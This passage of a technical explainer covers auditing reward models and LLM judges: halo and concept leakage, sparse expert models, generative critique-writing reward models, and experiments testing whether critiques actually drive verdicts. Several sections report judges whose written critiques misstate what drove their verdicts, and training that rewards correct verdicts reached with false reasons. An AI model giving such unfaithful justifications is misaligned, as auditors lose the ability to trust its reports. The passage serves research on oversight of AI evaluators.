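Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved rather than settled in the judges' favour. The second comparison was not pre-registered and might not have been run if the first had come out differently. The figures also depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human raters had halo between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the judges. The audit limited judges to short replies containing only scores, so it did not test how much halo they would show if they wrote out their reasons first. Asking for each competency in a separate call did reduce halo.

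People also show halo, but this is little reassurance to someone auditing a reward model, because a regression head trained on human ratings will learn whatever halo those ratings contain. If annotators gave fluent answers higher marks for correctness, training will teach the head to predict high correctness for fluent answers.

The audit's largest effect was on severity, with the most lenient and most severe judges differing by an average of 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An auditor should therefore be wary of reading much into a single score such as 3.5. Severity matters less for comparing two answers, because contributions depend on differences between two scores from the same model, and severity cancels out if it is the same for both answers. On some of the English essay sets, however, severity varied because the judges were relatively harsher on better essays.

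### Concept leakage

Halo is one way a score can carry information that its name does not describe. The general problem is called concept leakage, a term from research on models that predict a set of named concepts and then compute their output from those concepts alone. An attribute-based reward model has the same structure, so its reward can respond to fluency through a score labelled "correctness".

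The leaflet example from the previous section shows how this affects an audit. Answer A won by 0.15, and correctness, which has a weight of 0.4, contributed nothing to the margin because both answers scored 3.5. Suppose A would have scored only 2 for correctness with less smooth prose. Correctness would then have contributed 0.4 × (2 − 3.5) = −0.60, and Answer B would have won by 0.45.

The smooth prose therefore gained Answer A 0.60 through the correctness score, on top of anything it gained through clarity. The contributions don't show this, even though they still add up exactly. If the auditor decided that style mattered too much and set the clarity weight to zero, the 0.60 gained through correctness would remain.

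When an LLM judge scores one attribute, other attributes seem likely to affect the score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) notes that LLM judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. This casts doubt on what psychologists call discriminant validity, which requires scores with different names to measure different things.

Developers can also write leakage into the criteria. Feuer and colleagues instructed their judges to count factual accuracy, typos, and obedience to every instruction about style and formatting as part of correctness. Their definition of correctness adds that "short answers typically score higher on correctness", and their definition of conciseness includes the same remark about conciseness. A judge that followed these instructions would let length affect both scores, so it would mark Answer A down on correctness for running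 to 160 words, whether or not it detected the dosing error. An auditor who saw the low score might well conclude that the judge had detected the error.

Some leaks can be corrected. ArmoRM's developers could subtract verbosity from the other scores because the model scores it separately. They could not make the same correction if a confident tone raised the correctness score, because the model has no score for tone.

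An auditor can test for a suspected leak as He and colleagues do, by editing one property of an answer and recording which scores change. If she polishes Answer A's sentences but leaves the dose wrong, its fluency score should rise and its correctness score should not change. If she corrects only the dose, the correctness score should rise and the fluency score should stay the same. This method can find only the leaks she thinks to test for.

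### Experts that researchers name after training

Another approach lets the model learn its own attributes, which people name later, as in the model with 20 unnamed heads from the previous section. Researchers call such a model a mixture of experts, where each scoring head is an "expert" and the gate is a "router". Because training uses only pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the experts have no assigned meaning at first.

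Ordinary training does not give them much meaning either. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined a conventional model and found that its router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt. The experts' preferences were also substantially correlated. The researchers then built what they call a sparse mixture of experts, which has the same architecture but adds three penalties to the training loss:

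- The first discourages the router from spreading its weight over many experts for a single prompt.
- The second discourages it from relying on the same few experts for all prompts.
- The third discourages experts from agreeing, by penalizing correlation between their score differences.

The researchers tested both models on Reddit data with prompts from four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. Each model had five experts and received no category labels. After training, the researchers found the 50 examples on which each expert received the most weight, and named the expert after the most common category among them. In the sparse model, 84.8 percent of the new examples that gave an expert the most weight belonged to the category in its name, compared with 60.8 percent in the conventional model. For a question about whether to crush garlic ten minutes before cooking it,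 the cooking expert received 88 percent of the weight.

Distinct experts were also easier to recombine. The researchers adapted each model to individual preferences by adjusting only its router, using 50 examples. The sparse model improved by 25.8 points on a personalization benchmark and the conventional one by 9.6. However, the sparse model was less accurate on the Reddit data, at 70.2 versus 72.9 percent.

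A name like "cooking" doesn't show whether the expert favours long recipes or short tips. The weights can also mislead an auditor about individual judgments. Suppose the cooking expert has a weight of 0.8 for some prompt and the fiction expert has 0.2. The cooking expert scores Answer A higher by 0.1, and the fiction expert scores Answer B higher by 1. They contribute +0.08 and −0.20 to A's lead, so B wins because of the fiction expert, which has a quarter of the cooking expert's weight.

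The same group tried to solve this problem in *Beyond Routing Weights*, where they described each expert in the 20-head model by its largest contributions. To train that model, Wang and colleagues applied the three penalties to the experts' contributions instead of the router's weights. The descriptions cover both the type of prompt and the type of answer. One expert trained on Reddit data, for example, favours "cooking questions answered with references to specific authoritative sources and links".

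Within that one model, as the previous section reported, the expert and the full model agreed most often on examples chosen by contribution. Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a separate model for each way of choosing examples, trained with penalties to match:

| Examples with the largest | Agreement, same model | Agreement, matching models |
|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 77.9% | 57.6% |
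| Score difference | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 93.4% |

The first comparison might be unfair to the other two methods, because training had shaped the model's contributions. The second comparison avoids this problem, and the gap is larger.

High agreement doesn't always mean an expert is informative, however. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without the penalties, agreement rose to 99.8 percent because all the experts had learned to score answers nearly the same way. Removing an expert from that model changed its choice in only 0.02 percent of the selected pairs. With the penalties, the figure was about 8 percent on the Reddit data but only 1.3 percent on a second dataset, 700K.

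Penalizing contributions also lowers accuracy. It was 68.6 percent on the Reddit data and 83.6 percent on 700K, compared with 70.4 and 84.4 percent for the sparse model that penalizes router weights. The total loss relative to a conventional mixture of experts is probably larger, since the sparse model had already lost accuracy in the five-expert test.

The experts' names are less certain than their contributions. When attributes are fixed in advance, developers define "correctness" first and train a head to match the definition, so an auditor can compare the head's scores with new human ratings. Here the expert learns its behaviour first, and a language model then names it by guessing what ten examples have in common. Wang and colleagues tested these guesses by asking another language model whether new examples fitted each description, then correlating its answers with the expert's contributions.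 The average correlation was 0.42 on the Reddit data and 0.36 on 700K. Both were higher than for the other interpretable reward models they tested, but the descriptions still miss much of what the experts do.

Three of the 20 experts on 700K also received the same description, "exact adherence to output-format constraints", although training penalized experts for being alike. Another expert favours "broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers or instruction following". Few developers would put that on a list of attributes to reward, and an auditor who saw it would have good reason to look at the pairs behind it.

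## How a written critique is turned into a reward

A generative reward model has no aggregator. It takes in the prompt and the answers as text, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict that software can convert into a number. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the prompt, the answers and everything the model has written so far. If x stands for the prompt and answers, c for the critique and v for the verdict, the chance of a particular output is:

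P(c, v | x) = P(c | x) × P(v | x, c)

The second factor shows that the critique can affect the verdict. But this factor also contains x, so the verdict can depend on x alone, just as an LLM judge's verdict can be independent of its scores. Only an experiment that changes the critique can show how much it affects the verdict.

Recent models write more than a short explanation before the verdict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which first writes its own principles for judging the given answers. For the leaflet pair, the principles might be that the dose must match the leaflet and that the summary must stay within 100 words. The model then writes a critique based on these principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

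The model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies each request as chat or reasoning before judging the answers. For a chat request, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies its choices and compares the answers. For a reasoning task, such as a maths problem, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. In either case, it ends with the letter of the answer it judges better.

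RM-R1's rubric weights resemble ArmoRM's, but they appear only in the text the model writes. No aggregator applies them, so an auditor can't use them to recompute the verdict.

### Reading the verdict

The simplest method is to search the critique for a verdict in a fixed format. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several judges that use different formats. The main one writes the letter of the better answer. Another writes a score for each answer, and the higher score wins. A third sees only one answer at a time, so the order of the answers cannot affect its score.

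They also trained a version that writes two scores and then a letter, where only the letter counts. The letter can contradict the scores, as with the LLM judges in the previous section, and training does not penalize this.

Whole-number scores often produce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had LLM judges score answers from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation. On RewardBench, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17 percent of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35 percent.

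Developers can break many of these ties by reading probabilities instead of text. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Suppose that for Answer A a judge gives the score 7 a probability of 60 percent and the score 3 a probability of 40 percent, while for Answer B it gives 7 a probability of 90 percent and 6 a probability of 10 percent. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages differ:

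Answer A: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4

Answer B: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9

In the pairs that the judges had tied, the average identified the better answer about 70 percent of the time.

In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a model checks a maths solution step by step, then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability of "Yes". In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20 percent discount, and the solution counted the price of only one. A conventional scoring model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative model wrote that the bundle should cost $16 and gave the solution 0.0015.

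Once a model has written a critique, its probabilities contain less information. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.103 when it gave only a score and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. They think the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. If so, a near-certain verdict after a critique does not mean that the pair was easy for the model to judge.

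The remaining method adds a numerical head, like the one in a scalar reward model, that takes the critique as input. An early version, in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), used critiques from a separate language model, and the results depended heavily on which model wrote them. With one base model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning prompts from 55 to 75 percent, while critiques from a small Llama model lowered it to 43 percent.

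Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the reward model write its own critiques. Their model, CLoud, reads a prompt x and one answer y, writes a critique c, and then computes the reward from all three:

R = r(x, y, c)

CLoud can give any number as a reward, so ties are rare, but the step from critique to reward is as opaque as in a scalar reward model. If CLoud wrote that Answer A has the wrong dose and then gave it −1.2, an auditor could not tell how much of the −1.2 came from the dose. Liu and colleagues built their own CLoud model and found that its rewards varied little between critiques, even when the text changed a lot. The reward head may have relied mainly on the answer, or the critiques may have made the same point in different words.

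Some models have a numerical head that computes the score without using the critique. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns images, uses one head to produce the score and trains another to write critiques, both from the same internal representation of the image and the instruction. Learning to write critiques may improve that representation, and with it the scores, but the critique the model writes for a given image plays no part in producing that image's score.

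### Sampling several critiques

Generative reward models can choose their tokens at random according to the probabilities, so the same pair may get a different critique and verdict each time. Developers often sample several critiques and combine the results. For example, a model might write three critiques of the leaflet pair:

| What the critique notices | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
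| The wrong dose | 3 | 8 |
| Only the word limit | 6 | 7 |
| Only the smoother prose | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 21 |

Answer B wins on the total, although one critique favoured A. DeepSeek-GRM adds up its scores in this way. With 32 critiques, each answer's total lies between 32 and 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a score from 1 to 10. CLoud averages the rewards from its critiques, Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes", and J1 uses a vote over its verdicts. The gains are usually modest. Combining 32 critiques added up to 1.5 points of accuracy for J1 and about three for DeepSeek-GRM.

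Combining critiques makes the reward harder to audit because no single critique explains it. An auditor who saw only the third critique above would read an argument for the losing answer. If she saw only the first, she would not learn that the model missed the wrong dose two times out of three.

DeepSeek-GRM also uses a second model, the meta reward model, to filter its critiques. This model estimates whether each set of principles and critique is correct, and only the half it rates highest count toward the vote. Filtering improved accuracy further, but the meta reward model is itself a scalar model, so an auditor would have no explanation of why it kept some critiques and discarded others.

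### Learning to write critiques by imitation

Training usually begins with examples of critiques, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. Ankner and colleagues got theirs from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger language model, which gave detailed feedback on each answer. Their own model learned to imitate this feedback and then wrote new critiques of all the training answers. They trained the numerical head on the new critiques, with a loss that combines two goals:

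L = L_preference + λ × L_critique

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the rewards. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the model able to write critiques. Training the head on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own made CLoud significantly less accurate, probably because the head reads CLoud's critiques when the model is used.

RM-R1's training examples come from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues told these models which answer was better and asked them to justify the choice. Each example consists of the justification followed by the known verdict, so every example ends correctly. However, the stronger model wrote its reasons to fit a verdict it had already been given.

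Some evidence suggests that learning from after-the-fact rationales generalizes badly. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), a model trained on such rationales for three rounds improved from 84.3 to 90.4 percent accuracy on test pairs from the same source as its training data. On RewardBench, which it had not trained on, its accuracy fell from 67.0 to 58.2 percent. A second training set produced a smaller drop on RewardBench.

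Developers can avoid this problem by letting a model judge the pair without help and keeping the critiques that reach the right verdict. But Zhang and colleagues found that many of these critiques are still poor, since a guess is right half the time. They gave the critique writer a correct solution to compare against, which makes real errors easier to find.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers combined both approaches. They sampled several critiques for each set of answers, discarded those with wrong verdicts, and dropped any set the model always judged correctly, because it was too easy. For harder cases, they told the model which answer was best. Some of the resulting critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, and this was one reason the developers added reinforcement learning.

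### Rewarding correct verdicts

In the next stage, RM-R1, J1 and DeepSeek-GRM all train the model on its own outputs with Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each training example, the model writes a group of critiques with verdicts, and a simple rule gives each one a reward. The algorithm then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The rewards for RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM are based on the model's verdict, with no assessment of the critique itself. RM-R1 receives +1 if the answer it chooses matches the label and −1 if it does not. DeepSeek-GRM receives +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

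J1's developers built its 22,000 training pairs so that they could label the worse answer without asking people. For ordinary chat requests, they had a language model alter the request and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse one. For maths problems, the worse answer is one that reaches the wrong result. The pairs are cheap to make, but J1 learns to agree with the labels this method produces, which may not always match what people prefer.

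J1 also judges each pair in both orders. Under one of its rules, the model gets a reward only if it chooses correctly both times. A judge that always picks the second answer would choose B for the leaflet pair in the original order and A after the swap, so it would get no reward. The rule therefore uses only the verdicts to discourage judging by position.

### Training the critique writer with the scorer

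CLoud learns to write critiques by imitation, and its training does not select them for how well they help the numerical head. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* with LatentRM, a reward model made of two copies of a language model. One copy, the writer, produces a rubric, an evaluation of each answer and a written score. The other, the scorer, has a numerical head. It reads the text up to just before each written score and outputs its own number, which serves as the reward.

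The two copies learn together. The scorer learns to make the human ranking more probable given the text, and the writer earns a reward equal to the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the writer produces two critiques of the leaflet pair. After reading the first, the scorer puts B ahead of A by 2, and after reading the second, by 0.5. The writer's rewards are:

log σ(2) ≈ −0.13

log σ(0.5) ≈ −0.47

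The average is −0.30, so training makes the first critique more likely and the second less likely, even though both lead to the correct choice. Under RM-R1's rule, both would have received the same reward.

This rewards the writer for producing text that the scorer can use, whether or not the text is true. If the phrase "well organized" happened to raise the scorer's confidence in the preferred answer, training would favour critiques containing it. Lee and colleagues did take one precaution by withholding the human ranking from the writer. They considered giving the ranking to a helper model, but were concerned that it would invent justifications to match the label.

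LatentRM's written scores also have no direct role in the reward. When the written scores ranked the answers wrongly, the scorer often still ranked them correctly, and it did so more often than the scorer in a comparison model whose writer was rewarded for writing correct scores. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scorer uses the reasoning and doesn't just copy the written scores. An auditor who reads "Answer A: 8, Answer B: 6" could therefore be wrong about which answer LatentRM rewarded more.

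### Why correct verdicts do not require good reasons

When training rewards only the verdict, it has no direct way to favour good reasons over bad ones. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state this formally, and it follows from the expression for P(c, v | x) at the start of this section. Let R(v) be +1 for the correct verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The expected reward is the sum over every possible critique and verdict:

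E[R] = Σ_c Σ_v P(c, v | x) R(v)

The reward does not depend on c, so the critiques can be added up first. For each verdict, the probabilities of all the critiques that end in it add up to the total probability of that verdict:

E[R] = Σ_v R(v) Σ_c P(c, v | x) = Σ_v R(v) P(v | x)

If p is the total probability of the correct verdict, this becomes:

E[R] = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The critiques have dropped out. Two models with the same p earn the same expected reward, whatever reasons they give. Imagine two judges for the leaflet pair, where the correct verdict is B:

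| Judge | Critique | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answer A gives the wrong dose. | 0.6 | B |
| First | Answer A exceeds the word limit. | 0.3 | B |
| First | Answer A reads more smoothly. | 0.1 | A |
| Second | Answer B has a more cheerful tone. | 0.5 | B |
| Second | Answer A gives the correct dose and is clearer. | 0.4 | B |
| Second | Answer A reads more smoothly. | 0.1 | A |

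Both judges choose B with probability 0.9, so each has an expected reward of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The first judge usually identifies a real fault. The second never does, and 40 percent of the time it writes a false critique favoring A and then chooses B.

Training would not correct the second judge either. In a typical group of ten outputs, the judge would choose B in nine, and the average reward would be 0.8. Each of the nine is 0.2 above average, so the algorithm makes all of them more likely, including the ones that got the dose wrong. The first judge's critiques about the wrong dose would be reinforced by the same amount.

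In practice, the critique does have some effect on training. Training also penalizes RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM for moving too far from their state before reinforcement learning, and this penalty depends on everything the model writes. If the model started out writing sensible critiques, the penalty helps preserve them, but it would preserve flawed ones just as well, because it measures only how much the writing has changed.

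Good reasons can also lead to more reward over many examples. If a model's verdicts follow from its critiques, checking doses will help it choose correctly on other medical summaries, and training will favour the habit. The second judge would probably do worse on pairs where the more cheerful answer is wrong. This effect operates only through the verdicts, so it does not correct a false statement that leaves the verdict unchanged, or a critique that the model ignores when it chooses.

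A regression head for correctness is trained on ratings of correctness, but verdict-only training does not directly score the reasons a critique gives. Sun and colleagues therefore also train the model to prefer, among critiques that reach the correct verdict, those that support it better.

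## Whether the critique determines the verdict

Writing the critique first does not prove that it influenced the verdict. The leaflet critique, which faulted Answer A for its wrong dose and excess length before choosing B, could have come from at least three kinds of judge:

- A judge that always picks the second answer, and writes a critique to suit.
- A judge that is drawn to the second answer and so looks harder for faults in the first. It then chooses whichever answer its critique favours.
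- A judge that finds the faults, writes them down and chooses on that basis.

All three could produce the same text and the same verdict. The middle case shows that a critique can determine the verdict and still be unfaithful, because it doesn't mention that the position of the answers led to what it says. An auditor therefore needs to know both whether the critique affects the verdict and whether its reasons are the ones that mattered.

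Reading the critique cannot answer either question. Nor can schematic adherence, which only measures how well a judge's scores predict its verdicts. Researchers have to change something and see what happens to the verdict, and they have three main options:

1. They can change an irrelevant cue, such as a label, and leave both answers alone. If the verdict changes but the critique mentions only the answers' merits, it has left out a cause.
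2. They can change the critique, or the criteria behind it, and leave the answers alone. In the notation of the previous section, this compares P(v | x, c) with P(v | x, c′) for the same x.
3. They can change an answer in the way the explanation names, for example by correcting the dose in Answer A.

### Changing an irrelevant cue

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran the first kind of test on five small open-weight language models judging summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries of a document, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

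The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional method, which builds a summary from sentences in the document. They then compared five conditions:

- **No label.** The judge sees only the document and the summaries.
- **True label.** The first summary carries the language model label and the second carries the traditional one. (The name is loose, since a language model wrote both.)
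- **Swapped label.** The two labels trade places.
- **Empty badge.** The summaries carry credible-looking labels with no useful information.
- **Late correction.** The judge gives a verdict with the swapped labels, then sees the true ones and judges again.

For verdicts, the study mainly measures how much of the movement caused by adding a label goes toward the choice the label favours, as a share of all movement. It also reports the size of the shift toward that choice. If a judge picks the first summary 540 times in 1,000 without labels and all 1,000 times with the true labels, the shift is 0.46 and the share is 100 percent. The share would also be 100 percent if only one verdict had moved, so the size is a better guide to how strongly a label sways a judge. For explanations, the researchers took pairs where the verdict stayed the same and measured how much the explanation's text changed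 and whether it moved closer to a description of the favoured label.

The next table gives the number of times each judge chose the first summary out of 1,000 pairs, and how often it changed its verdict after the late correction:

| Judge | No label | True label | Swapped label | Empty badge | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
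| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Without labels, the judges split almost evenly and never declared a tie, although the instructions allowed ties. Adding labels to the same summaries changed hundreds of verdicts, so the verdicts depended on more than the text.

It is hard to say what determined the verdicts. If the judges simply preferred work labelled as a language model's, they should have switched to the second summary when the labels were swapped, but they still favoured the first. Tapwal and colleagues describe this result inconsistently, as negligible movement toward the misleading label and as a continued preference for the side it indicates. It is just as puzzling that Mistral-7B, which chose the first summary every time under both sets of labels, changed its verdict in 76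 percent of cases when the labels were corrected midway. The correction may have acted as a hint that the first verdict was wrong.

The explanations changed too. Among pairs with the same verdict, the reported change was between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this were the average distance between explanations, it would be extraordinarily high, because on the study's formula any value above 0.5 means that two texts point in opposing directions. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the study also defines. The evidence that explanations adopted the label's point of view is weaker. About 43 percent of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25 to 35 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's were closer to the favoured label's description, but the share was at most 10 percent for each of the other three judges.

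Under the printed instructions, these judges give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the verdict. The experiment shows that labels can sway a judge, but it doesn't test whether writing a critique first would have helped.

A second set of instructions told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The judges then called between 710 and 840 of the 1,000 unlabelled pairs ties, which is much closer to what people did. With the true labels, ties fell to between 76 and 215 and the judges chose the first summary between 660 and 920 times, so naming sensible criteria did little to stop an irrelevant cue from influencing them.

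Tapwal and colleagues also changed the style of one summary, by padding it with redundant text or making it sound more confident. These edits moved fewer verdicts, with shifts of 0.04 to 0.11 under the plain instructions and 0.08 to 0.14 under the four criteria. But under the four criteria, about half to 70 percent of the explanations used language that matched the cue. An auditor who reads praise for a summary's "detail" should probably check whether the summary contains more information or just more words.

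The researchers call a judge "cue-invariant" if irrelevant cues change neither its verdicts nor its explanations, and they treat this as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. Cue-invariance is different from faithfulness, since a judge that wrote "I chose the first summary because a language model wrote it" might be perfectly faithful but would not be cue-invariant. Their formal definition of faithfulness is unusual. In the notation used here, it requires that P(v | x, c) = P(v | x), which a critique with no influence on the verdict would satisfy. The study is therefore better evidence about what sways judges' verdicts than about whether their critiques influence those verdicts.

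### Fixing the evidence before the scores

The remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence early. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Every note must quote or point to a passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes become fixed. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
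3. The judge combines the scores with equal weights, gives a verdict and justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

For the leaflet pair, a note might quote the dose in Answer A next to the dose in the leaflet. The judge could not later drop that note on the grounds that A is well written.

With this procedure, the judges declared ties in 824 to 937 of the 1,000 unlabelled pairs. With true labels, swapped labels or empty badges, they declared 816 to 928 ties, and the remaining choices were split almost evenly. After a late correction, the judges changed their verdicts in 5 to 22 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 85 percent under the plain instructions.

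These are large improvements, and ties were the right answer for most of the pairs. But a judge that declared every pair a tie would score even better on this test, so the labelling experiments can't show whether the procedure would still detect a real difference, such as a wrong dose. The study also reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and it covers only summaries and only judges with at most 9 billion parameters.

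The procedure doesn't guarantee that the notes determine the verdict either. The judge is told to use only the notes, but the printed prompt still includes the labels and both summaries. A stricter version would show the scorer only the notes and have software add up the scores, as ArmoRM does. The scores would then fully determine the verdict, although a label could still influence the judge's notes.

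### Replacing the reasoning

Giving a judge different reasoning about the same answers tests more directly whether the reasoning matters. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging in Latent Space*, using the 8-billion-parameter version of a judge called LatentGRM. Before giving a verdict, LatentGRM produces a sequence of continuous states instead of written reasoning. Each state is a weighted mixture of the numerical representations of several possible tokens. The researchers trained LatentGRM to compress written evaluations into these states, at about eight tokens per state.

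The judge also receives a rubric, and the experiment changed one criterion in it. In one example, a user asks who created Superman. One answer names the two creators in a sentence, and the other adds a paragraph of history. The original criterion was concision, and the reversed version was thorough detail. The researchers also prepared a paraphrase of the original criterion, to check that new wording alone did not cause the effect. A separate language model wrote the edits and checked them in a fresh call.

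The researchers had LatentGRM reason about 398 pairs of answers under both the original rubric and the reversed one. They then put the original rubric back in the prompt and replayed the states the judge had produced under the reversed one. The rubric and answers were the same as in the original run, and only the reasoning differed.

They measured the effect in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of one verdict divided by the probability of the other. Positive values mean a shift toward the answer that the reversed criterion favours:

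| Rubric in the prompt | Rubric behind the reasoning | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 (baseline) |
| Reversed | Reversed | 4.58 |
| Original | Reversed | 2.75 |

A shift of 2.75 multiplies the odds by about 16, which would move an evenly split judge to 94 percent confidence. The paraphrased criterion had a much smaller effect, and the influence of the replayed reasoning grew as the judge received more of it. These results are good evidence that the judge uses information in the reasoning when it chooses.

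The reversed rubric moved the judge's preference before it had produced any reasoning, so the prompt has some direct influence, and the reasoning may not determine the verdict alone. The 2.75 is an average change in preference, and Yuan and colleagues do not translate it into a share of verdicts that flipped. A judge that began with 99 percent confidence in the other answer would still have about 86 percent after a shift of 2.75, so its verdict would be the same.

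The result may not carry over to plain-text critiques either, since LatentGRM's states are a different medium with their own training. An auditor can't read them directly. The researchers trained a second model to turn them back into text. On one test set, it recovered every criterion's status (met, partly met or not met) in 94 percent of evaluations, but that test used states derived from existing written evaluations, not ones LatentGRM had generated. The recovered text also did not affect the verdict, so it is the kind of explanation Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, in which a second component describes what the first one did.

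Some evidence also suggests that a model can often judge well without writing out its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on the same data, one to write out its evaluation in full and one to output only the verdict. When each model took a majority vote over five attempts, the verdict-only model scored 91.6 percent against the other's 91.8 on one of four test sets, and 86.6 against 81.1 on another. It was about three points behind on the other two. A model that writes critiques might still depend on them, but a good verdict is weak evidence that it does.

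### Looking inside the judge

Researchers can also intervene on a judge's activations, the numbers each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight evaluators and ran interventions on 41 judges. They copied activations from a run on one input into the same layer of a run on another and checked whether the verdict changed.

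In the median judge, this began to flip the verdict 58 percent of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable from the activations only at about 91 percent. The middle layers therefore already contained something that later layers could use to reach the verdict, even though a simple readout could not yet detect it.

The interventions also located some biases. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33 to 54 percent, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. The researchers could also remove a direction in the activations that carried length bias, but that alone did not make the judges agree with people more often.

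The judges' activations predicted the human labels better than their verdicts did. On the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is actually worse, 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, which is below chance. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the human label from a judge's activations, reached 84.6 percent. Much of that accuracy could have come from length, since a classifier that saw only length scored about 80 percent. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent when they shuffled the labels.

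The probe helped much less on benchmarks where length doesn't reveal the answer. On one of them, it beat the judges' verdicts by only about one point. It gave no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored a single answer against a rubric.

The study reads the verdict from the model's scores for the possible verdict tokens and describes no critique before it, so the results apply most directly to judges that answer at once. They don't show that when a judge writes a critique first, its verdict is already fixed. "Halfway through the network" means halfway through the layers that produce one token, whereas a critique takes hundreds of tokens, and the model runs through all its layers for each one. To test whether the verdict is fixed before the critique, researchers would have to check whether the model's activations at the end of the prompt already predict the final verdict, and then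 whether different critiques could change it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that their evidence supports two claims: that someone can decode a preference from the activations, and that changing the activations changes the verdict. They do not make the further claim that the judge used the information found by the probe when it reached its own verdict. In fact, the correlation between how early an intervention could change a judge's verdict and how much the probe improved on that judge was only 0.06.

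The researchers also found that direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut, is unreliable. It estimates a component's importance from what the component adds directly to the final output. These estimates correlated at only 0.31 with the measured effects of removing components, because 82 percent of the biased effect they traced passed through other components first. An additive breakdown is exact for a weighted sum because nothing comes after the sum, but it can miss most of what a part of a network does, since most parts feed into other parts.

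### Changing the answer as the explanation predicts

The last kind of test works without a critique from the reward model. RewardExplainer, from He and colleagues, is a separate language model that writes explanations for an existing scalar reward model. Given a prompt and two scored answers, it proposes short descriptions of behaviour that the reward model may be rewarding, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A rewriting model then makes the two edits described in the first section. If the reward model does reward the behaviour, adding it to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's reward.

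For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring answer rambled about mammals and wings and had a reward of 0.30. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised its reward to 3.03. The higher-scoring answer began by stating that cattle cannot fly, and its reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75 when the rewriter moved that point to the end. Both results fit the explanation, but the first edit also added a plain, correct statement to a confused answer, so the reward model may have been responding to accuracy as well as directness.

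He and colleagues also use the tests for training. RewardExplainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes several candidate explanations for each pair, and the researchers test them all. A second round of training makes explanations that passed in both directions more likely than ones that did not. No one has to supply a list of attributes, and the trained explainer can explain a new pair without running the tests again.

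The evaluation used three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each model and three explanations per pair. After both rounds of training, 38 to 48 percent of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The rate was 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without special training, and 19 to 23 percent for an older method based on a fixed list of attributes. The trained explainers did better, but most of their explanations still failed in at least one direction.

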